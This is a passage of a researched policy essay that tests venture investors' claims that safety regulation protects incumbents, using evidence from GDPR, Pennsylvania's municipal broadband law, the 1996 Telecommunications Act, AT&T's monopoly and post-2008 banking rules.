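### What a $10 million rule does to a small company

Much of the investors' case would hold even without lobbying, because a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for small companies. Suppose a rule costs every company $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion, but 50 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 million, which would probably put it out of business. The large company also loses $10 million, so it benefits only if weaker competition adds more than that to its profits. On revenue of $1 billion, this may not take much.

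Now suppose lawmakers exempt companies with revenue below $100 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost if everyone pays | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |
| $99 million | about 10% | nothing |
| $101 million | about 10% | about 10% |
| $1 billion | 1% | 1% |

The exemption reverses the result for the smallest companies, giving them a slight advantage over the largest. But it moves the barrier to the point where a company is becoming a serious competitor. If a company keeps 10 per cent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs, it earns almost $10 million just below the threshold and almost nothing just above it. Its revenue must reach $200 million before it is as profitable as it was at $100 million. Some owners would stop expanding their companies, or sell to an incumbent that already pays the $10 million. A cost that rose in proportion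 to revenue would avoid this sudden drop in profit, though testing a dangerous product may cost the same whoever makes it.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe a 1987 paper by Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who found that American workplace-safety and environmental rules fell more heavily on small companies, an effect they called "predation by regulation". The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had met it. He presumed that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers.

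Carpenter and Moss think both conclusions go beyond the evidence. The cotton-dust rule could have survived because the public liked it, or because almost anything is hard to change in Washington. A finding that small companies suffered more does not show who wanted that result.

### A test for capture

Stigler argued that the true purpose of a law should be deduced from its effects, so whoever gained was presumably meant to gain. This inference is weak because nearly every rule makes somebody better off. If health inspectors close the dirtiest restaurants in a city, the clean ones will get more customers, even if none of their owners ever spoke to an official.

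Carpenter and Moss, of Harvard, therefore define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should:

1. say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough that someone could prove them wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
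3. show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

By this standard, some famous evidence looks weak. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one well-placed observer expected the commission to come to side with the railroads. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the best American case of capture, but even there they find proof of the airlines' intent and influence elusive.

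The public interest is the hardest part to apply, since people disagree about what it is. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket comparing a policy with the goals Congress stated in the statute. That works reasonably well for an agency that drifts from its mission, but not if the industry shaped the statute. State legislatures, for example, passed most of the truck limits Stigler studied. Carpenter and Moss also admit that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss real cases, because companies seldom leave a record of such plans. They accept this risk because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake.

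Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. It is weak if the industry has made the rule worse but the public still benefits from it. Andreessen and Gurley treated evidence of capture as a reason not to regulate, but that follows only when capture is strong. Companies can also capture a regulator to loosen the rules. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and consider it the more typical worry of recent decades.

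A rule that keeps out competitors by accident can still ruin a start-up, but it needs a different remedy from a rule that incumbents shaped for their own benefit. Limits on lobbying and on moving between jobs in government and industry don't fix honest mistakes.

### Google, Facebook and the EU's privacy law

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) measured how the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) affected competition, without assuming that anybody had captured the regulation. The GDPR restricts what companies may do with personal data. Enforcement began on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. The law imposes costs and legal risks that a large company may find easier to bear, though it is not a licensing law, because companies do not need permission before they start.

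The study covers the vendors that websites hire to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Johnson and colleagues took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States and Canada, and worldwide, and kept 27,303 after removing duplicates and sites that never loaded. Their software opened each homepage as if from France and recorded which vendors' computers the browser contacted. They did this 14 times between late May and December 2018, starting just before enforcement.

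A week after the deadline, the average site had cut its number of vendors by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, which increased market concentration. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and two equal competitors score 5,000. The index rose by 17 per cent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and by 25 per cent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competing vendor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time.

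Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in the index, which fell slightly without them. Yet both companies lost customers. Google Analytics went from 78 per cent of sites to 72, and Facebook from 50 to 45. They had a larger share of a smaller market, and the study has no data on prices or profits, so it isn't clear that the law made them richer.

Concentration rose by 25 points both on sites that used a known consent or privacy tool and on those that didn't, which suggests that website operators themselves chose the larger vendors. They may have thought Google was the safer partner legally, or just that its product was better. The data here do not support a popular explanation for such effects, that consumers will give consent to a famous company but not to an unknown one.

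By the end of 2018, vendor use and overall concentration were back to about where they had started. Among the four largest types of vendor, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the deadline, by 6.3 per cent. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the peer-reviewed version in *Management Science*, reports the same pattern.

The immediate drop is convincing evidence of the law's effect, since three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before enforcement and no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law, because even American sites had to follow it if they targeted Europeans. The use of vendors had also been growing before the law, so it could return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until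 the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their smaller vendors because they had learned to comply or because they had noticed that nobody was enforcing the law.

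## Did telecom regulation protect the incumbents?

Telecom regulation protected AT&T from competition for most of the twentieth century, but regulators and courts also made many of the decisions that later let competitors in. Gurley's two telecom examples are more recent. He was right that Verizon lobbied for a 2004 Pennsylvania law against city-owned networks, but Philadelphia went ahead with its network anyway, and the network failed for other reasons. He was also right that a few companies came to dominate the industry after the Telecommunications Act of 1996, but much of that dominance came from mergers and from the government backing away from rules that had helped newcomers.

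### Philadelphia's city-wide Wi-Fi

An ordinary Wi-Fi access point covers a house or a café and needs its own cable to the internet, so covering a whole city that way would take thousands of cables. Tropos Networks, the start-up that Gurley's firm had backed, sold access points that form a mesh network, passing data to one another by radio until it reaches one of the few with a wired connection. The network sets each packet's route as the packet travels, according to the technology magazine Baseline. Philadelphia's network eventually had 4,500 nodes, according to RCR Wireless News' *MBB Philadelphia*.

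The city announced its plan in August 2004 and at first meant to own and run the network itself. Verizon, the local telephone company, soon began lobbying the state legislature for tighter limits on such projects, according to the local news site Technical.ly (2015). Pennsylvania had a law against them by the end of November.

The telephone companies based their argument for the law on a 1993 bargain with the state, described in Spotlight PA's *The Disconnect* (2022). They promised to make broadband available to everyone in Pennsylvania by 2015, even in unprofitable rural areas, and in return got lighter regulation and higher profits. They said it was unfair to let local governments undercut them while they were paying for this. The argument was self-interested but not absurd, since the companies later met the state's deadlines.

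The law, in Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Network modernization plans* (2010), is narrower than Gurley's account suggests. A city or county may not sell telecom services to the public until it has asked the local telephone company, in writing, to provide them. The company has two months to agree, and if it does, it must deliver within 14 months of receiving the request. If it declines, the city can go ahead. The company only has to match the data speed the city requested. The law doesn't mention price, so the company could apparently block a cheap public service by offering an expensive one.

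But the law restricts only local governments and bodies they set up, so a private start-up could still build a network anywhere in the state. The law also covers only services provided "for compensation", which seems to leave out the free downtown Wi-Fi that Gurley said the mayors wanted. Tropos sold equipment to cities and their contractors, so the law threatened its customers, not the company's own right to do business.

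### Why the network failed

Verizon waived its right of first refusal for Philadelphia in an agreement signed hours before the governor approved the bill, according to InternetNews' *'Wireless Philadelphia' Sparks Concern*. The bill exempted any community with at least one paying subscriber by 1 January 2006, but city officials did not expect a working network until that summer, RCR Wireless News' *Phillie's Wi-Fi plan hinges on governor* reported. Philadelphia, the state's largest city, had enough political weight to get the waiver, but a small town probably would not have.

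In October 2005 the city accepted a bid from EarthLink, an internet provider that wanted to expand beyond its shrinking dial-up business. EarthLink would pay for the whole network, own it and keep the subscription revenue, but would offer poorer households service for $9.95 a month. The plan soon went wrong. According to Philadelphia Magazine's *Power* (2008), EarthLink first expected to spend $10 million, but the cost tripled and the network was still incomplete. An Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2008) put the network's cost at $17 million. Wi-Fi signals also had trouble getting through walls, according to Governing's *Untangling Philadelphia's Wireless Mess*.

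Comcast and Verizon meanwhile cut their prices below EarthLink's, even though their connections were several times faster. When EarthLink shut the service down in June 2008, the service had 5,942 subscribers, only 908 of them from the programme for low-income households. Even if every subscriber had paid the usual rate of about $20 a month, revenue would have been roughly $1.4 million a year. EarthLink offered to give away the network and $1 million in cash, but found no taker because city officials thought the network would cost taxpayers millions of dollars a year to run.

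The incumbents beat EarthLink mainly on price and speed, and the competition made broadband cheaper for people in Philadelphia. That is roughly what competition should do, even though the newcomer lost.

Gurley himself gave a different explanation in 2009. He told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) that Philadelphia's network had cost two to three times as much per square mile as those in some smaller cities and had taken about ten times as long to build (*National Broadband Plan Workshop* transcript, 2009). In his slides, he blamed bureaucracy, political grandstanding and disputes over where to mount the equipment, as well as lobbying. Tropos then had 750 customers, most of them American municipalities. Oklahoma City's police and fire services used a network covering 555 square miles. Meinrath (2008) argued in *Success Depends on Public Investment and Civic Engagement* that the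 press had mistaken a few famous failures for the end of municipal wireless. The state laws may have reduced Tropos's sales, but they did not destroy its market.

The Pennsylvania law did more damage later, in rural areas. For years hardly anyone invoked it, and the telephone company Windstream said it had received only three requests from local governments since 2010. Then federal pandemic money paid for new public networks. DRIVE, an economic development group created by two counties, wanted to extend its network to four more and needed permission from seven telephone companies, two of which objected. DRIVE had expected to spend about $25,000 on lawyers and spent more than four times that. A 2019 study for a state agency, cited by Spotlight PA, found that the threat of lawsuits kept many communities from trying. The total effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the networks that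 towns never proposed.

This is a fairly good example of capture, since Verizon's intent and its lobbying are both on record, as Carpenter and Moss's test requires. In 2019 and 2021, legislators introduced bills to roll back the restriction. The telephone companies' trade association opposed them, and both died in committee.

### How many states restrict city networks?

According to TubeGraph, Gurley said that companies got municipal broadband outlawed in more than 22 states within about two years. Counts of states that restrict it vary because some include only bans and serious obstacles, while others add milder hurdles. BroadbandNow's *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* counted 25 states in 2019. A later BroadbandNow count, reported in Telecompetitor's *Broadband Laws*, found 17 with restrictive laws and four with lesser obstacles. Gurley's number is plausible if milder hurdles are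 included, but "outlawed" is too strong for a law like Pennsylvania's.

States have also been repealing these laws. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for community-owned networks, listed 19 states in *Preemption Detente*, then reduced the figure to 17 in May 2021 after Arkansas and Washington had removed their barriers. Colorado followed in May 2023, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2025). The institute's more recent *The State of State Preemption* lists 16. Most of the barriers have therefore survived almost twenty years after the first fights.

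### The bargain behind the 1996 Act

Gurley's second example involved much more money. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996 to increase competition and bring in new technology faster. At the time, a few regional companies, the Baby Bells, ran most local telephone networks as monopolies. They had been part of AT&T until the 1980s and were not allowed to sell long-distance calls in their own regions.

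Blair Levin, the FCC's chief of staff when Congress passed the Act, describes its main bargain in a16z's *Beyond Preemption*. The Bells could enter long distance and television, and in exchange they had to open their local networks to competitors. Before selling long-distance service, a Bell had to meet 14 conditions. Under section 253, states and cities could not prohibit anyone from offering telecom services, because Congress feared that state officials would protect the local telephone company.

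The most important duty was to share the wires. Running a new line to every house is expensive, and a newcomer has no customers to pay for it. Under the Act, the newcomer could rent the Bell's line, sign up customers, and build its own network once it had the revenue. The FCC based the rent on the future cost of an efficient network rather than on what the Bell had spent.

Setting that rent was very difficult. Suppose customers pay $25 a month for a telephone line. If a newcomer can rent the line for $10, it can charge less than the Bell and still make money. But it then has little reason to build anything of its own, and the Bell has less reason to improve a network that its competitors use. If the rent is $23, the newcomer has $2 left for billing, advertising and customer service, and will probably go bankrupt. The right figure depends on costs that the Bell knows much better than the regulator.

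The newcomer also relied on its main competitor. When it won a customer, a Bell technician often had to connect the line, and every week of delay kept that customer paying the Bell.

### Why so many entrants failed

Newcomers grew slowly at first. In December 1998 they served about 3 per cent of the traditional local market, according to congressional auditors' figures on govinfo, and most of them sought business customers in cities. Two years later their share was still below 7 per cent (Backover, 2000, *Despite competition, regional Bells still rule local lines*). By then, only New York and Texas had met the law's standard for an open market. But the newcomers' share kept rising and reached nearly a fifth of all lines by the end of 2004, according to FCC counts.

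Many individual companies did not last that long. They had borrowed heavily to build networks before they had customers, and needed investors to keep lending. When technology shares crashed in 2000, the loans stopped. NorthPoint, Rhythms and Covad, which rented telephone lines to sell fast internet access, all filed for bankruptcy in 2001. The Act had encouraged a rush of investment, but so had overly optimistic forecasts of internet traffic. Telecom companies in Europe, which operated under different laws, collapsed at about the same time.

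Court rulings made things worse for companies that rented lines from the Bells. In 1999 the Supreme Court threw out the FCC's first list of what the Bells had to share, though it upheld the pricing method in 2002. A federal appeals court rejected revised sharing rules in 2002 and again in 2004. A company deciding whether to build its business on rented lines could not know which lines would still be available in three years, or at what price.

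After the 2004 ruling, the FCC, by then under a different chairman, ended newcomers' right to rent the complete package of line and switching that many of them used. In the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Telecom Then, AI Now*, Levin says the long-distance companies then "sued for peace" and let the local companies buy them. SBC, a Baby Bell, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. Verizon bought MCI soon afterwards.

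### Gurley's figures

According to TubeGraph's notes, Gurley said that the four largest telecom companies had 48 per cent of the market in 1996 and 85 per cent four or five years later. The notes do not give a source or specify the market, but he most likely meant local telephone lines. Eight companies, the seven Bells and GTE, held most of those lines in 1996 and were of broadly similar size, so any four of them would have had about half. By the summer of 1999, six of the eight were merging into two, as Kimmelman (1999) told Congress. Those two, SBC and Bell Atlantic (later Verizon), would each control about a third of the country's lines. Together with the two unmerged companies, they would hold nearly all the lines that the original eight had held.

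If this reading is correct, the jump from 48 to 85 per cent means much less than it appears to. The Bells had monopolies in different regions. When a company serving Texas bought one serving California, households in both states still had only one choice for local service. The mergers did eliminate potential competition, because the Bells had told Congress that they would compete in each other's markets. But the government had to approve those mergers, and it could have blocked them without changing the Act.

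The Act still played some part in the mergers. The opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing around the same time attributed the "urge to merge" partly to the Act's changes to ownership rules. The number of telecom mergers submitted for approval had risen by almost half since 1995, and their total value had increased eightfold. In *Economic and Political Consequences of the 1996 Telecommunications Act*, written before most of the newcomers had failed, Hazlett took stock prices as evidence that the mergers were associated with benefits for consumers, and thought the Act was modestly increasing competition.

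Gurley also cited a figure from his own business, venture capital, where telecom equipment fell from 15 per cent of investment to under 1 per cent within ten years. He had a good explanation. Start-ups that make network equipment need telecom companies to buy it, and if only a handful are left, each can delay a purchase or demand a lower price. But the ten years also included the crash, which left the industry with far more cable in the ground than it could use and little reason to order more. Telecom equipment's share could also have shrunk simply because investors preferred something else, such as internet companies.

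His 2009 testimony also fits poorly with his later argument. He told the FCC that an oligopoly had been "recreated" under the previous president, George W. Bush, who took office almost five years after the Act became law. In his slides, he regretted the loss of the competitive carriers that used to buy the newest technology. Many of those carriers had existed only because the Act let them rent the Bells' lines. By that account, equipment start-ups suffered when competition rules were weakened or withdrawn, which is different from claiming that regulation had protected the incumbents all along.

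The Morgan Stanley study that Gurley cited on returns to the largest companies dates from 1999, too early to settle whether regulation protected the telecom incumbents. AT&T and WorldCom, which owned MCI, were among the industry's largest companies that year. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and SBC bought AT&T for only about $16 billion in 2005. The Bells did well in this period, but neither of these long-distance incumbents survived it as an independent company.

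### Was the Act a failure?

Economists who dislike regulation have usually blamed the sharing rules. Crandall's *Managed Competition in U.S. Telecommunications* (1999) called the Act a "maze of new regulatory responsibilities", and Brookings' *Competition and Chaos* (2005) argued that regulators had tried to manage competition and produced disorder. In AEI's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (2026), Mark Jamison concludes that the Act succeeded mostly where it removed legal barriers and did worst where it tried to manage competition. All of this criticism is about poor regulation of incumbents on behalf of newcomers, so it offers little support for the idea that the incumbents wrote the rules for themselves.

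Levin defends the Act, but he was one of the officials who carried it out and has a reputation to protect. He concedes that the FCC may have got the rents wrong but thinks two less famous decisions mattered more. When someone with a mobile phone called an ordinary telephone in the mid-1990s, the local company could charge as much as 15 cents a minute to complete the call. The FCC limited the charge to the actual cost, which was close to zero. AT&T's wireless business then introduced a cheap plan with 500 minutes included, and mobile phones stopped being a luxury for doctors and builders. The FCC also refused to let local companies charge internet providers by the minute, so people could stay online for hours at a flat price.

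Adam Thierer, who followed the Act as an analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation, told a16z that the best results came where Congress left a technology alone, as it largely did with computing and the internet. Levin replied that the FCC had "regulated on behalf of" the internet by restraining the telephone companies. Both are partly right. An internet provider in 1996 needed no licence, but it would have had a much harder time if the local telephone monopoly could have charged it any price.

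The interview came from Andreessen's own firm, and according to its introduction, both guests thought the national framework had worked on balance. Gurley had presented the same law as a disaster. The firm was interested in the Act as a model for federal AI rules that would override state rules, so it had a reason to prefer the more favorable interpretation.

### AT&T's protected monopoly

The older history gives the investors stronger evidence. AT&T was powerful well before 1921, the year to which Blank traced its monopoly. After Alexander Graham Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, thousands of independent telephone companies started up, and by 1907 they had about half the market. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines, which made their telephones much less useful.

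The Justice Department threatened to sue AT&T. In December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice-president, wrote a letter promising that the company would sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies without approval, and let independent telephone companies use its long-distance lines. The promises, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, ended the threat and left AT&T intact.

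In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone company mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. The commission approved nearly all of them. State regulators generally preferred one company in each area and controlled its prices. One respectable reason for this was that shops in a town with two unconnected telephone systems had to subscribe to both. Requiring the companies to connect their systems would also have solved that problem, without giving anyone a monopoly.

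AT&T's FCC-approved terms of service also prohibited customers from attaching equipment that it had not supplied, so an inventor with a better telephone could sell it only to AT&T. Outside companies that wanted to carry calls had difficulty too. MCI applied to the FCC in 1963 to build a radio link between Chicago and St Louis, and the commission took six years to approve it. This is close to what Gurley feared for AI. A start-up had to ask permission, the incumbent could object at every stage, and the delay alone might put the start-up out of business.

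### How the government opened the market

Four federal decisions gradually undid this system. The first ended an antitrust case in 1956. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly but had to license its almost 8,000 existing patents to other American companies for free and stay out of unregulated businesses, including computers. The patents, which covered the transistor, helped young electronics companies but did much less for anyone who wanted to start a telephone company, because a free patent was of little use without a connection to AT&T's network.

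The second decision concerned the Carterfone, a device that linked a two-way radio to an ordinary telephone. AT&T told customers not to use it. In 1968 the FCC ruled that people could attach any equipment that did not harm the network. AT&T responded by requiring customers to rent a protective adapter from it. During the 1970s the FCC replaced the adapter with a registration scheme, which let manufacturers sell a product to anyone once they had shown that it met published electrical standards. Answering machines, fax machines and cheap modems followed, and millions of people later used those modems to reach the internet.

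The third was the 1982 settlement of another antitrust case. AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became the seven Baby Bells in 1984. It kept the long-distance business, where MCI and Sprint now had equal access to local customers. AT&T's share of long distance fell from around 90 per cent to under 60 in about ten years. Local service remained a monopoly, which Congress tried to change in 1996.

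In 1985 the FCC let anyone use certain radio frequencies without a licence, as long as their equipment stayed within power limits. Microwave ovens and industrial machines already used these bands, so few companies thought them valuable. Engineers later used them for Wi-Fi. Tropos, in which Gurley had invested, could sell a city-wide network only because of this decision, so his investment depended on rules the FCC had written for newcomers.

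### Which rules kept newcomers out

The harmful rules usually gave an incumbent a say over its competitors or limited how many companies could enter. AT&T's ban on outside equipment and Pennsylvania's right of first refusal are examples of the first kind. Early mobile phone licensing is an example of the second. In the early 1980s the FCC allowed only two carriers in each area and reserved one place for the local telephone company. It awarded other licences after long hearings. Levin says well-connected applicants won these licences and then resold them, delaying service by five to ten years. The FCC began auctioning licences in 1994 and deliberately offered enough for several new national carriers. Companies still needed a licence, but many more could get one. Mergers have since reduced the number of carriers, and Levin considers it too low.

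Newcomers did best when they could enter by meeting a published technical standard that was the same for everyone. The government could still require approval in advance. Telephone makers had to register their products with the FCC, and Wi-Fi equipment also needs authorisation before sale. Thousands of companies got approval because the tests were cheap and the outcome was predictable. Incumbents' duties to share their networks were less dependable, since the incumbents always had a reason to resist them and a court or a new FCC chairman could remove them.

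An AI licence could resemble either kind of rule. If any developer could get one by passing a clear test at a reasonable cost, telephone equipment would be the better comparison, and the investors' prediction would look too pessimistic. But while an engineer can measure whether a telephone puts too much voltage on a line, nobody in 2023 had an equally simple test for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI regulator would therefore have had to rely much more on judgement, which would have given the largest companies more to argue about and more reason to lobby.

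## Did banking rules after 2008 favour the largest banks?

The investors were roughly right that the largest American banks are much bigger than they were in 2008 and that very few people have started a bank since, but their explanation is weaker. The biggest banks gained most of their share of the industry before the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010, first through mergers that deregulation had allowed and then through the takeovers of 2008. New banks had also become rare by 2009. Regulation probably helps to explain why they stayed rare, but much of it came from the officials who approve new banks rather than from the Act.

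Andreessen had used the Act as his main example of "bootleggers" winning, and he repeated the argument on a podcast in July 2023. He said that lawyers and lobbyists had written much of it and that the same powerful banks still dominated (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*). According to TubeGraph's notes, Gurley claimed that the number of new banks "essentially dropped to zero".

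### What the Act asked of large and small banks

A bank lends mostly other people's money. The shareholders' stake, called capital, absorbs losses first, so a bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital is insolvent once it loses more than $5 on those loans. In 2008 several of the largest banks came close to insolvency, and the government rescued them for fear that one failure would cause others. A bank is "too big to fail" if its creditors expect such a rescue. They will lend to it at lower interest rates, which gives it an advantage over a small bank that the government would allow to fail.

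Congress did not break up the largest banks. In May 2010 the Senate rejected, by 61 votes to 33, an amendment that would have capped their size. The Act instead gave banks more duties as they grew:

| Bank's total assets | Main duties under the Act as passed |
|---|---|
| Any size | Check that mortgage borrowers can repay; stop most short-term trading with the bank's own money |
| Above $10 billion | Run stress tests; accept examination by a new consumer protection bureau; charge lower debit-card fees |
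| $50 billion or more | Pass the Federal Reserve's stress tests; write a resolution plan; meet stricter capital and liquidity rules |

In a stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would have enough capital left. A bank that falls short may have to stop paying dividends. A resolution plan, or "living will", explains how a bank could go through bankruptcy without bringing down others. Liquidity rules require a bank to hold enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly, to survive a run. The Dodd-Frank Act also let the government take over a failing financial company and impose the losses on its shareholders and creditors. Under a separate international agreement, regulators required the most important banks to hold extra capital, with the amount rising as they grow.

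These duties are quite different from a flat compliance cost, which a very large bank can easily afford. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest banks, complains about them. It argues that the $50 billion line gave smaller banks "a much greater incentive" to grow than large ones, and cites Federal Reserve research showing that much of the industry's growth since 2009 came from banks below the line. The Forum has an obvious interest in making its members look less dominant, but a company that had shaped regulation for its own benefit would be unlikely to have chosen these rules.

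Andreessen's claim about lobbying has more support. Congress left many of the details to regulators, and the banks fought over them for years. Regulators did not finish the Volcker Rule, a ban on short-term trading, until December 2013. But the banks were mostly trying to weaken the rules. Carpenter and Moss would call success in that effort corrosive capture. This lobbying supports a different warning from Andreessen's, that leading companies may weaken a safety law until it no longer works.

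### When the big banks grew

Andreessen is right in dollar terms. Fortune's *By every measure the big banks are bigger* (2013) put JPMorgan Chase's assets at $2.4 trillion, and S&P Global (2026) gives $4.425 trillion for the end of 2025, an increase of 84 per cent. But the assets of all federally insured banks also rose over the same years, by 71 per cent, from $14.7 trillion to $25.3 trillion, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Statistics At A Glance*. The comparison is approximate because JPMorgan's figure includes businesses outside its insured banks.

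Market share is a better measure of whether the largest banks gained at the expense of others. According to the Federal Reserve, the ten largest held about 20 per cent of commercial bank assets in 1990 and a little over 50 per cent in 2006. The Federal Reserve's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2008* (2009) puts their share at about 54 per cent after the first crisis mergers. The most recent figure is 52 per cent, from dd4all's undated data page *US banking concentration*.

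The share held by the four largest banks followed a similar path, rising from about 11 per cent in 1990 to just over 40 in 2016, according to the Federal Reserve (2018). The data page now lists it at 39. The Brookings Institution's *The big four banks* (2016) uses a measure that produces higher figures, 52.5 per cent in 2008 and 51.2 in 2014. The series count banks differently, and one source is weak, but none shows a large increase after the Act.

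The largest banks' rapid growth before 2008 followed deregulation. For much of the twentieth century, many states limited a bank to one office or one county, and federal law restricted expansion across state lines. Congress removed most of the interstate limits in 1994, and in 1999 it let banks combine with securities firms and insurers. The Brookings Institution attributes the growth of the four largest banks to these two laws. The old rules had also protected incumbents, but those were small local banks, much like the small oil refiners in Stigler's example.

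The 2008 crisis also increased the largest banks' share of the market. That year JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. Officials encouraged such mergers because the alternative was often a disorderly failure. Fortune reported that by 2013 the five largest banks made 42 per cent of all bank loans, up from 38 per cent before the crisis. The largest takeovers came before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, so comparing 2006 with 2013 could lead someone to blame the law for growth that came partly from earlier mergers.

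The same thing happened on a smaller scale in May 2023, when First Republic failed and regulators sold it to JPMorgan. JPMorgan already held more than a tenth of the country's deposits, so federal law would have barred it from buying a healthy bank, but the law makes an exception for failing ones. Emergency sales may therefore enlarge the biggest banks even when the government wants fewer of them.

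This evidence does not show that Dodd-Frank solved the problem it addressed, and reformers did not get the smaller banks they wanted. But to show that safety rules had favoured incumbents, one would have to show that the Act made the largest banks grow, not just that it failed to shrink them.

### Do creditors still expect a rescue?

Size is less of an advantage if large banks can no longer borrow cheaply because creditors expect a bailout. The interest creditors charge gives some indication of what they expect. *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) uses it to estimate how expectations changed for six large American banks, including JPMorgan and Citigroup.

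A creditor's expected loss on a loan to a bank is the chance that the bank becomes insolvent, multiplied by the chance that the government does not rescue it, multiplied by the amount the creditor would then lose. Suppose a creditor lends $1 million to a bank that has a 1 per cent chance of insolvency in a year, and would lose half the money without a rescue. If the chance of no rescue is 5 per cent, the expected loss is $250 a year. If it is 13 per cent, the expected loss is $650, and the creditor will want more interest even though the bank is no more likely to become insolvent.

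Borrowing became more expensive for large banks after the crisis, even though they had more capital, which should have made it cheaper. Berndt and colleagues estimated the banks' insolvency risk from their accounts and the prices of their shares, options and debt. After controlling for that risk, they found that large-scale borrowing cost these banks roughly 170 per cent more than before the crisis. They concluded that creditors now took the possibility of losses more seriously.

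The American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) estimates that the chance of a large bank being rescued fell from about 95 per cent before the crisis to around 90 per cent afterwards, and eventually to as little as 80. The average was still about 87 per cent. The large banks' advantage had therefore shrunk, but creditors still thought a bailout much more likely than not.

The direction of this result is more reliable than the percentages, which depend heavily on the model. An earlier version, which Duffie summarised in EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, also showed the chance of a bailout falling, but by a very different amount, from 65 per cent to 20. The timing fits Dodd-Frank's new powers over failing banks, but creditors had also just seen the government let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, which alone might have made them more cautious.

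The finding counts against Andreessen's argument. A bailout subsidy is probably the largest favour the government does for a big bank, and it existed before Dodd-Frank. Duffie also argued that as the subsidy shrank, the largest banks lost a reason to expand quickly with cheap borrowed money. If the Act caused even part of the fall in the subsidy, it reduced the incumbents' advantage.

### The collapse in new banks

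Gurley's claim fits the numbers better. The table adds together the new commercial banks and savings institutions in the FDIC's records, with 2004 taken from FDIC's *Statistics At A Glance* for the previous year:

| Year | New banks | Year | New banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 129 | 2015 | 1 |
| 2005 | 179 | 2016 | 0 |
| 2006 | 194 | 2017 | 5 |
| 2007 | 182 | 2018 | 8 |
| 2008 | 97 | 2019 | 13 |
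| 2009 | 31 | 2020 | 7 |
| 2010 | 11 | 2021 | 11 |
| 2011 | 3 | 2022 | 15 |
| 2012 | 0 | 2023 | 6 |
| 2013 | 2 | 2024 | 6 |
| 2014 | 0 | 2025 | 4 |

BauerFinancial's *Will 2025 Be the Year for a De Novo Comeback?* counts 1,243 new banks from 2000 to 2008. Subtracting the FDIC's figures for 2004 to 2008 leaves about 115 a year for 2000 to 2003, if the two counts are compatible. Some researchers exclude new subsidiaries of existing banking companies, and by their count even fewer banks opened after 2009.

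The number of new banks fell by 84 per cent between 2006 and 2009, the last full year before the Dodd-Frank Act. Investors may have expected new rules once the government proposed its reforms in June 2009, but the number had already halved in 2008. The Act therefore cannot have caused most of the initial collapse, though it could still have prevented the recovery that usually follows a recession. ABA Banking Journal (2018), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, points out that 191 banks opened in 1990, as a recession began, and another 1,500 over the next ten years. It counted only thirteen entirely new banks in the eight years after the Act.

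Regulators had also made entry harder before Congress acted. In August 2009 the FDIC, which must approve a new bank's deposit insurance, extended the period in which a new bank had to follow its approved business plan, and get the FDIC's agreement to change it, from three years to seven. The FDIC had reason to be strict, because new banks were failing more often than others. In 2010, 3 per cent of them failed, compared with 2 per cent of all banks, according to Banking Strategist's *De Novo Bank Chartering Trends*. In Georgia a third of the new banks failed.

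Few people applied to open national banks after 2008. *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters these banks, shows that applications fell from 57 in 2006 to 22 in 2009. From 2011 to 2016 the OCC received four and approved three, so it was not turning away many applicants. Investors may have stayed away because they expected a refusal, or because small new banks no longer seemed worth investing in.

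### How much was due to low interest rates?

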